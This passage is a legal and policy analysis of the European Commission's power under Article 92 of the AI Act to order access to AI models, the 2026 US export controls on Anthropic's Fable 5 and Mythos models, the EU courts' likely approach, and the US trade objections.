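These rules apply to fines, but the Implementing Regulation does not provide for a hearing before an access decision, so a company may first learn the exact terms when the order arrives. Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers some further rights from the EU's general law on market surveillance. That law normally requires an authority to give a company at least ten working days to comment before it takes a measure, except in urgent cases. This right should apply before the Commission withdraws a company's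 model, and the company could argue that it also applies before an access decision.

A company gains little by waiting for a case to expire. The Commission has five years to impose a fine for refusing access, starting only when the refusal ends. That period also pauses while a case is before the EU courts. Once a decision imposing a fine becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect the money.

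### What a court would look for

A company that receives an access decision, whether or not it is based in the EU, has two months to challenge it before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The General Court decides only whether an access order is lawful, but if a company challenges a fine, the court can also lower or raise the amount under Article 101.

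The closest precedents for such a challenge come from competition law, where the Commission can demand "necessary" information from companies. Three cases suggest how judges might approach the AI Act.

In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled an order that required a German cement maker to answer a long questionnaire. More than two years into its investigation, the Commission had still described its suspicions so vaguely that the company could not tell why the questions were necessary. An access decision that stated its purpose only as "investigating systemic risks" would have the same weakness, particularly if the AI Office already held the company's safety reports and answers. A stronger decision would name the risk, such as help with cyberattacks, and explain why the Commission needs each component.

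The Commission threatened Qualcomm, an American chip maker, with a penalty of €580,000 for each day it delayed answering questions about its prices. Qualcomm objected that the questions were excessive and would take an enormous amount of work to answer. The General Court dismissed its challenge in 2019, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2021. The EU courts treat information as necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose that it would help to establish an infringement, and they accept a heavy burden if the investigation justifies it. A company is therefore unlikely to defeat an access decision just by showing that compliance would take a lot of work.

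Meta objected to an order for internal documents containing certain search terms, because the search would also catch irrelevant and private papers, including employees' medical information. In 2020 the president of the General Court partly suspended the order. The sensitive documents then went into a virtual data room, where a few officials could examine them with Meta's lawyers present. The General Court rejected Meta's main challenge in 2023, and Meta appealed. A company asked for access to its model's weights could ask the court for a similar arrangement, with named evaluators working on the company's own machines. It would have a good argument for urgency, because a later ruling could not undo a leak.

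These cases can't settle how far an access decision may go, because they concern answers and documents. Someone who holds a copy of a model's weights can run the product itself, so judges may demand stronger reasons for access to weights. Article 2(4) of the Implementing Regulation gives them some room to do so, because it describes the elements to be opened as those "necessary to achieve the objectives" of the evaluation. But the Commission does not need to suspect an infringement to evaluate systemic risk under gateway (b), so it may have less to prove at the start than in a competition case.

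The length of court proceedings favours the Commission. HeidelbergCement won its case five years after the order, when the Commission had already closed its investigation. A frontier model will be long obsolete after five years, so for most companies a request to suspend the access decision will matter more than the final judgment.

### Keeping a model out of the EU

A provider that dislikes these powers can decide not to offer its model in Europe. Companies have held back AI products from the EU before, mostly for a few months:

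- Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not open it in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data protection authority.
- OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU at the end of February 2025.
- Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

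The Commission could not yet issue access decisions, so none of these companies was avoiding one. Data protection law was the main issue for Bard and, according to Axios, for Meta. The cases show that companies will delay a product over legal uncertainty, but they are poor evidence of how a company would respond to a demand for its weights.

Meta's case also shows how hard it is to exclude the EU completely. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gives no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, but it allows Europeans to use other companies' products that contain the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that excludes the EU has to exclude it for such products too. If an American company built Llama 4 into an app and sold it in Germany, the Commission could still treat Meta as the provider.

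Leaving the EU entirely would be very expensive for the largest companies. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 attributes 29% of its revenue to Europe, the Middle East and Africa, several times the maximum fine even if the EU accounts for only part of it. But Alphabet could keep selling advertising and older models in the EU and hold back only its newest model, which would cost it much less. A company that earns most of its money from one leading model would find this harder, because European customers could move to a competitor.

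Staying out of the EU market is most effective before a model's first release there, because the Act's duties attach at that point and a later exit doesn't remove them. If the company refused to comply with an access decision before leaving, the Commission could still fine it.

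## US export controls and the EU's efforts to get access to Mythos

Even if a provider is willing to obey an access decision, its own government may forbid it to. This became a realistic prospect in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models while the EU was still negotiating for access to one of them.

### Negotiations before the ban

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it generally because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to a few dozen security firms and technology companies, and to the US government, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *License to model* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer's account of the episode, Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Members of the programme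 could repair such flaws before attackers learned of them, but the EU's institutions were not members.

In May, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The invitation reportedly came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

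Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported on 28 May that Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco that day. They made the trip and pressed the company's leaders for access. Anthropic maintained that it needed clearance from Washington before it could give any foreign government access, and Quartz reported that US officials had already blocked at least some of its attempts to widen the programme. The US government therefore had an informal veto over access to Mythos before it issued any order.

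Around 1 June, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. An ENISA source warned that this had "not yet been confirmed", according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements.

The Commission's power to demand access was still two months away. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier had given the most direct warning, apparently in May, when he told reporters that once the power began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that Virkkunen, asked in June about the AI Office's staff and technical capacity, replied that access to models would become mandatory from August "where necessary". She did not commit the Commission to using the power on Mythos.

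### The order of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government review powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A week later Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

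On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports and takes effect at once. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

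The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, described the result as close to a working cyberweapon and complained that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that some people gave a different explanation for the order, claiming that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms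 company without permission.

Allies got no exemption. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the British government asked for one and learned there was "zero chance". Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) quoted Regnier's objection on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The following week a senior EU policymaker discussed the ban in Washington. Virkkunen told Bloomberg that she too had raised it with the Trump administration, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

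Reports disagree about whether the ban cut ENISA off from a model it was already using. The Next Web counted the agency among the organisations that lost access, and PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, also reported that ENISA had had access. The better evidence is the Commission's own confirmation on 1 July that Anthropic's offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", reported in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The ban probably interrupted an agreement that the two sides had not yet put into practice.

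### The end of the controls and ENISA's access

On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

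Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for the approved US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for its other partners, both American and foreign. From 30 June, ENISA's access to the model no longer required a licence, but ENISA still had to wait for it.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). About 100 days had passed since the offer, and the export controls had been in force for only 18 of them. Most of the delay therefore had other causes, such as the continuing consultation with Washington or the negotiations over security.

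Anthropic gave ENISA access after what Regnier called "constructive engagement", not under Article 92. There was therefore no access decision, no list of components that Anthropic had to open and no fine if it refused. An Article 92 evaluation would also have concerned compliance or systemic risk, whereas Virkkunen had argued that Europe needed such models to find weaknesses in its technology supply chains. ENISA, which works on cybersecurity, is separate from the AI Office but supports the Commission department to which the office belongs, so its findings could give the office a reason to investigate.

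The Commission had a good legal argument for ordering access to Mythos 5 from 2 August, even though it was not on general sale in the EU. Fable 5 was on sale there, and the two share an underlying model. The Commission could therefore have treated Mythos 5 as a version, with weaker safeguards, of a model already on the EU market, and used gateway (b) to investigate its potential for cyberattacks.

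Anthropic gave ENISA access 39 days after the Commission's power to order access took effect. Anthropic knew about the power, so the threat of an order may have helped. But Anthropic had offered access in June, before the Commission could order it, and OpenAI had given access in May. Both companies also want to sell to European governments, which may have been another reason to cooperate. The case is equally weak evidence that the AI Act speeds up access and that the power is unnecessary.

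### The US review framework and foreign testers

After the controls on Anthropic ended, the US government continued to influence who got new models first. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed and got the administration's go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) recounts that later that month CNBC's sources described the administration as dictating who could use the latest models, while a White House official denied that it approved releases.

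In August the administration went ahead with the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June. Under it, government agencies use classified benchmarks to test models with advanced cyber capabilities before release, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The administration did not publish the framework.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies cannot treat the reviews as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The centre is an advocacy group and a frequent critic of Trump, but the events support its argument. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had let the government test Fable 5 and had received approval to release it. The export order still came three days after the launch, so a company that refused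 a review could expect no better treatment.

It is unclear whether the framework limits what developers may share with other governments. Conner (2026) listed this in *The Many Open Questions* among the questions outsiders could not settle in mid-October, because the text was still secret. A provider could therefore tell the Commission that it had agreed with Washington not to share a model, and the Commission would have no published text to check this against.

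In September the US Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had tested them. The stated reason was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appears to have complied, since it had not given AISI its new Mythos 5.1, which was available only to US organisations. Three months earlier, AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

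The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, allowing American developers to give AISI early access again. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report, but neither the White House nor the two companies had confirmed it. The reported reversal concerns only Britain, whose AISI had worked with the companies for years. The reason for the original request would apply to any foreign tester, including the AI Office.

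Delays also make the EU's access less useful. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, and by the end of the month Anthropic had a newer version that no foreign organisation could use. If US agencies always test first and foreign partners wait for months, European evaluators will often study a model that its developer has already replaced.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the Commerce Department's June letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule in the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. This rule lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach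 military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

The second ground fits the models' abilities, because foreign spies would want a model that finds unknown software flaws. It doesn't fit the scope of the order, because it explains a ban on users in China better than a ban on users in Belgium. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using this rule against every foreign person. On the first ground, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and public notice that the statute requires.

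The larger dispute was over whether letting people abroad use a model counts as exporting it. Anthropic had not shipped a model abroad. When a user in Paris types a question, a computer in the United States runs the model and sends back only the answer. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. That suggests most members thought the department did not already have this power.

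The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user of Fable does not receive such a release, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the code. Commerce might answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which requires only the model's answers. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of copying therefore does not seem to be enough to make access a deemed export.

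Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers Commerce a better argument. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as working code for a cyberattack. The export would then be the answer rather than the model. The argument's weakness is that the June letter covered the models as a whole, so it also barred foreigners from harmless uses such as asking for a recipe. To defend such a ban, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

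Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question in that case.

The answer matters to the Commission because it can ask for several kinds of access, and US law does not treat them alike. If Commerce imposed a new control on a model, the likely position would be this:

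| What the Commission orders | Would the provider need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights sent to Brussels | Yes |
| European evaluators working with the weights or source code in California | Yes, as a deemed export |
| European evaluators using the model from Brussels through an API | Disputed, but Commerce required one in June |
| US citizens testing the model in the United States and reporting to the Commission | Probably not, unless the report contains controlled information |

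Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest case under US export controls, because they are the technology itself. The US government could therefore most easily block the Commission's most intrusive demands. Inspecting the weights in a secure room at the company's offices would ease most worries about theft, but it would not solve the licence problem if the inspectors were European.

None of these licence requirements applies by default. The Biden administration imposed a general control on the weights of advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it, and the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have ended. No conflict would arise unless the US issued a new letter or rule, though a letter can take effect within hours, as the June case showed.

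### A deadline in Brussels and a licence in Washington

Suppose the Commission gives a US provider four weeks to let three European evaluators work with a model's weights on the provider's machines in California. In the second week, the US Commerce Department sends the provider a letter like the one Anthropic received.

If the provider obeys the Commission, it breaks US export law. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The directors would have to approve the access and could go to prison for it, so it's very unlikely that any of them would agree.

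If the provider refuses, it risks an EU fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a large company, this could far exceed the American fine, but the Commission cannot imprison anyone. Its threat to remove the model from the EU market would also be much weaker, because a ban as broad as the June one would already have stopped all European use of the model.

Leaving the EU market would not cancel the pending order. It could only spare the provider the same problem with its next model.

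The provider's best option is to apply for a US licence and tell the Commission at once. A formal ban by another government is among the strongest reasons a company could give for extending the deadline. But US rules allow the agencies up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, much longer than the four weeks in this example. The provider also couldn't predict the decision. The members of Congress had to ask Commerce what its criteria for a licence were and who in the administration would decide.

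Commerce can move faster, since it exempted the first trusted partners from the June order after two weeks. The Commission could request the same exemption for its evaluators. But a licence application normally identifies the recipients and the intended use, so US officials would learn who was testing the model and why, and they could refuse the request.

The provider could still give the Commission its own test results and safety documents, as long as they contained no technical details controlled under US law. The Commission could also appoint American evaluators, because the AI Act's criteria for experts concern competence and independence, not nationality. An expert from a US testing organisation could work with the weights in California and send the Commission the findings. If this would answer the Commission's questions, the principle of proportionality would make it hard to insist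 on European evaluators.

### Whether US compulsion excuses a refusal in the EU

The AI Act has no exception for providers whose own government forbids them to comply. No court has considered the question under the Act.

A company would probably first argue that Article 101's requirement of intent or negligence was not met, but this argument is weaker than it looks. In competition cases, the EU courts treat an infringement as intentional if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct restricted competition. A provider that reads an access decision and still withholds access knows what it is doing, so it would have to argue that its conduct was excusable rather than accidental.

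Competition law gives that argument some support. In *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative, so a company does not infringe them if national law requires its conduct and leaves it no choice. That case concerned French law, however, and the Court may be less willing to let a non-EU government release a company from a duty under EU law.

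The *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1988 is closer to the conflict over AI models. American exporters of wood pulp objected that the Commission could not punish them for fixing prices, because a US statute exempted export cartels from US competition law. The Court rejected the objection because the statute allowed such cartels but did not require them, so the exporters could have obeyed both legal systems. The Court did not have to decide what would happen if a company could not obey both, which is the position a provider would be in under an is-informed letter.

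The provider could also plead force majeure, which in EU law normally means abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances that the company could not have avoided even with all due care. An export ban is outside a company's control, but since June 2026 American developers cannot easily call one unforeseeable. The Commission would ask whether the provider had applied for a licence, warned the Commission in time and offered other forms of access. A provider that had done all this, rather than using the US letter as an excuse, would have a strong case.

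Even if these defences failed, the Commission would have to take the conflict into account when it set the fine. *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021) suggests how the Court might approach this. An EU law forbids European companies to obey certain US sanctions, including those on Iran, but the Court still required judges to weigh the losses a company would suffer if it disobeyed the sanctions. The judges could also consider whether the company had asked the Commission for an exemption. The AI Act doesn't forbid anyone to obey US export controls, so a provider that had sought an export licence and been refused could expect at least as much leniency.

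These arguments are much weaker when the US government makes a request rather than issuing an order. Under the reasoning in *Wood Pulp*, a company that can lawfully comply with both governments must do so. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after US requests, although both companies had reason to fear an export order if they declined. If a provider withheld a model from the AI Office because of such a request, the Commission could reply that no law had prevented the provider from giving access. The provider might therefore prefer a formal US order, because it would provide a better defence against the Commission.

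## US trade and sovereignty objections, and the EU's replies

US officials and companies have complained about European technology rules for years, but very few of their complaints concern the AI Office's power to demand access to a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. Most are about two laws on online platforms: the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms can favour their own services, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal content and other risks on platforms. A smaller number are about the AI Act as a whole or its Code of Practice.

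### Who has objected to what

The trade associations BSA and CCIA Europe made the most specific objections to the access powers, in their comments on the draft Implementing Regulation. Both accepted that the Commission may evaluate models but disputed how far it may go. They relied mainly on EU law and security, not on trade.

Individual AI companies have said less about the AI Office's access powers. When Google signed the Code of Practice in 2025, it warned against requirements that expose trade secrets, but it did not mention evaluations. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

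The US government's clearest intervention on the AI Act was a letter from its mission to the EU in April 2025. According to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the mission considered the draft Code of Practice too burdensome and asked the EU to pause the Act's entire phased introduction until it had dealt with American concerns. MLex's *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* reports that several European governments also received the letter. A pause would have delayed the power to evaluate models, though that power was apparently not the reason for the request. The Commission refused to back down, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*, and published the Code that July.

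The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates and enforces US trade agreements, publishes an annual report on foreign trade barriers. *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026) found that the report listed the AI Act as a barrier in both 2025 and 2026. St. Louis works for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the listing.

The AI Act does not seem to be one of USTR's priorities. USTR (2026) did not mention it when announcing the report. CCIA (2026), the American parent of CCIA Europe, welcomed the report's attention to digital taxes, platform regulation, restrictions on cloud services, local content quotas and forced payments to news publishers, but did not mention access to AI models. Being listed in the report does not mean much by itself, since CCIA (2025) had proposed 516 digital barriers in 61 countries for inclusion.

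Other submissions are just as general. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged USTR to defend American companies against discriminatory treatment abroad. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, listed the AI Act among several EU laws that each cost, or will probably cost, major US technology firms over $100 million a year. That estimate covers compliance with the whole Act and doesn't separate out the cost of an evaluation.

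In Congress, too, the main targets are the platform laws. In July 2026, 25 lawmakers urged President Trump to act against Europe's tech rules (Foo, 2026) and open a trade investigation of the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026). In April, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had told the House Ways and Means Committee that he wanted to see "outcomes" on digital rules from the EU, South Korea and Australia (The Korea Times, 2026).

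### What the 2025 trade deal did and did not settle

The EU and the US agreed on a trade framework in July 2025 and issued a joint statement about it on 21 August. PYMNTS reports that before the final talks, the US Trade Representative had asked the EU to exempt American companies from enforcement of the Digital Markets Act while the two sides discussed the law, and had also objected to the AI Act. The EU rejected the demands.

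The EU and the US now describe the result differently. The Commission says the joint statement "does not include any commitment on EU digital regulations", as quoted by PYMNTS. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the digital laws had been "kept out of the trade talks" (Brussels Signal (2025)). But Greer said in December 2025 that the deal had "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025).

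The closest the joint statement comes to covering access decisions is a promise by both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU made one specific concession there, agreeing not to introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for traffic. Greer could call an access decision an unjustified barrier, but the statement is a political document with no procedure for deciding whether he is right.

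In April 2026 the EU and the US were negotiating a regular dialogue on digital regulation. The EU insisted that its rules were not negotiable but was willing to involve the US government in implementing them, according to Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026). This concession matters for Article 92 because US officials could influence which models the Commission evaluates, which components it asks for and who does the testing, without any change to the Act.

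### "The rules target American companies"

Trump has said that foreign digital taxes and market rules "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" and that they spare China's largest companies. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, quotes this in support of a broad trade investigation (ITIF, 2026).

The systemic-risk rules fall mainly on American companies, which built 26 of the 33 models in Epoch AI's count. A witness before the House Energy and Commerce Committee cited a similar imbalance for 2024, with 40 leading models from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. Any rule for the most capable models would fall mainly on American companies, whichever government wrote it.

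The EU replies that the Act applies to models based on their capability, not their developers' nationality. The compute threshold also covers models from Mistral and from Chinese developers. European opposition to the law supports this reply, since European governments and companies would have had little reason to resist a law that burdened only their American competitors. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models, partly out of concern for European developers, but the rules were adopted anyway. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined dozens of other European business leaders in asking for a two-year delay to the Act's main duties.

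Neutral rules can still be enforced selectively. The Commission's first information requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, but its access decisions may look much more one-sided. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the AI Office can download and test their models without an order. It would need an order mostly for closed models, and nearly all of the leading closed models are American. The office could therefore examine Chinese models just as closely as American ones and still issue access decisions only to US companies. It could answer suspicions of selective enforcement by publishing a list of all the models it has tested, but neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation requires one.

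### "Forced disclosure of source code is a trade barrier"

The closest a senior US official has come to this argument was on 23 July 2026, when Greer described two DMA measures on Google's Android and Search as "de facto forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft" in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). USTR also put the EU on its watch list for intellectual property problems that year, apparently for the first time, according to MLex's *EU added to USTR Special 301 watch list over IP policy concerns*.

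Greer's description fits the DMA better than it fits Article 92. The DMA may require a platform to open its technology or data to competitors, whereas an access decision under Article 92 opens a model to the Commission and its appointed experts, who may use what they see only for the evaluation. A competitor such as Mistral would gain nothing from an inspection of OpenAI's code unless someone leaked the code.

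Trade agreements offer a better test of the argument, because governments have written down when one country may demand source code from another country's companies:

| Agreement | What it forbids | Exceptions a regulator could use |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA (US, Mexico and Canada, 2020) | Requiring source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software | Any regulator or court, for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure |
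| US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement (2020) | The same | The same |
| EU–Japan (2019) | Requiring transfer of, or access to, source code | Competition and intellectual property cases, plus general exceptions for measures necessary for aims such as public order, health or safety |
| EU–UK (2021) | Requiring transfer of, or access to, source code | Courts, competition authorities, intellectual property enforcement, and regulators protecting users' safety online, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure |

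USMCA and the US–Japan agreement support the EU's position. Both were meant to stop governments from demanding source code as a condition of entering a market, but both let regulators examine code in a particular case. An access decision concerns one provider and a stated purpose, so the Commission could fit it within that exception quite easily, as long as its safeguards against disclosure are good enough. If an American official called Article 92 a trade barrier, the EU could reply that the United States reserved the same kind of inspection for its own regulators.

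The reply that regulators are commonly exempt is only partly right, because the EU's own agreements are stricter. The agreement with Japan has no general exemption for regulators. If the Commission demanded source code from a Japanese developer, Japan could object, and the Commission would probably have to show that the demand was necessary for safety or another listed aim. With a British developer, the Commission could use the exception for online safety, but that exception fits an investigation of dangerous capabilities better than a check of paperwork. The EU secured a much broader exemption in its later agreement with New Zealand, which covers authorities checking compliance with any of their laws.

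None of these clauses binds the EU in its dealings with the United States. The two have no trade agreement with a source-code clause, and their longest attempt at a comprehensive agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, failed. An American company cannot rely on the clause in the EU–Japan agreement, because WTO rules let the members of a free-trade agreement limit its benefits to one another. In 2023 the Biden administration withdrew American support for a source-code rule in WTO talks, arguing that governments needed room to regulate technology.

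The clauses may also fail to cover model weights, which matter most to the companies. They protect source code, and the American texts also protect algorithms expressed in that code. USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps. Weights are learned numbers, so on an ordinary reading they are neither source code nor algorithms. The negotiators finished these texts before the current generation of models existed, and no trade tribunal has decided whether the clauses cover weights. If they don't, the traditional source-code argument protects the programs around a model but not the model itself.

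US law nevertheless lets Washington retaliate without showing that the EU has broken a treaty. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, USTR can investigate foreign policies that burden or restrict American commerce, including services and investment (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是"301调查"？*). It can respond with tariffs or restrictions on services.

### "Foreign officials should not oversee American technology"

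Vice President JD Vance made the best-known version of this argument in Paris in February 2025, when he warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on US technology companies. Ten days later Trump signed a memorandum objecting to the authority that foreign governments claim over American companies beyond those governments' borders. In it, he promised tariffs and other responses to foreign rules that are discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to transfer money or intellectual property from American companies to a foreign government. The memorandum does not mention the AI Act, but a US official could cite its wording to oppose an order for model weights.

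The EU replies that anyone who sells in its market must follow its rules. A Commission source told Il Sole 24 Ore in July 2026 that the rules "are impartial", pointing out that the Commission had warned TikTok the same day. Šefčovič has stressed that elected institutions adopted the rules, according to TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax*.

The United States follows the same principle in other fields. Under a 2020 law, a foreign company can lose its place on American stock exchanges if US inspectors cannot examine its auditor's work. China had refused such inspections for years, citing sovereignty and state secrecy. In 2022 it agreed to let the inspectors work in Hong Kong, and they reported full access by the end of the year. The American regulator could not force its way into China, just as the Commission cannot force its way into a data centre in California,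 so it relied on the companies' wish to stay in the US market.

The comparison has limits, because model weights are far more sensitive than audit papers. Some models can carry out serious cyberattacks, and a government may reasonably treat those models more like military technology than financial accounts. It might then object to a foreign inspection even if the developer had agreed to one, as the US export controls of June 2026 suggest.

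The reply about market rules is also weaker for unreleased versions of a model, which the Commission believes it can evaluate. An order for access to an unreleased version could affect an American company's plans for its American customers, who have no say in EU law. The Commission would have a stronger case if it limited any measures after the evaluation to the version sold in Europe. But companies often prefer to run one version everywhere, so a change made to satisfy the Commission could still affect American users.

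### How Washington has reacted to EU fines

With no access decision publicly known, the best available evidence is how the administration reacted when the Commission fined American platforms.

| EU decision | American reaction |
|---|---|
| September 2025: Google, $3.5 billion, under antitrust rules | Trump threatens a Section 301 case within about a day |
| December 2025: X, €120 million, under the DSA | Greer protests within days, and USTR then names European companies it could restrict |
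| July 2026: Google, €890 million, under the DMA | Greer protests the same day, and Trump announces a Section 301 investigation the next |

In September, Trump threatened the EU with a Section 301 case over fines on Google and Apple (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). In December, USTR warned that US law permitted "fees or restrictions on foreign services" and named companies including DHL, SAP and Mistral (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). The EU cites Mistral as proof that its AI rules are neutral.

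Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when he announced the July investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). He complained that the Google fine had come without an explanation, but 冯 notes that the Commission had published its reasons. ITIF had already argued for an investigation of the DMA in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), and it welcomed the announcement.

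The administration has been much quicker to threaten a digital trade case against the EU than to open one. USTR was preparing a case in December 2025, and Trump announced one seven months later. But USTR's list of press releases from 25 September to 18 November 2026 includes no such case. USTR could have opened one in August or after 18 November, so the list does not prove that the administration dropped the idea. Greer's main complaint about the EU that autumn was about a €3 billion loan to Airbus from the EU's investment bank, as Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026) reports.

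The EU cannot assume the threats are empty. In July 2026 the administration used Section 301 to put tariffs on dozens of trading partners over forced labour. The tariffs covered the EU, which the administration accused of enforcing its rules too weakly, according to Magenta (2026). Section 301 is more important to Trump because the Supreme Court struck down his earlier "reciprocal" tariffs. Greer said at Harvard on 3 December that tariffs and limits on market access are how a government enforces its trade interests (Furman (2026), in *Jamieson Greer at the IOP Forum*).

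An access decision would be less likely than these fines to provoke an immediate public threat from the US, because it takes no money from the company and both sides can keep it private. The AI Act's information requests offer limited evidence of this. In the weeks after the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their break-ins, none of USTR's announcements concerned the AI Act. But questions are much less intrusive than access, and other parts of the US government could have protested privately.

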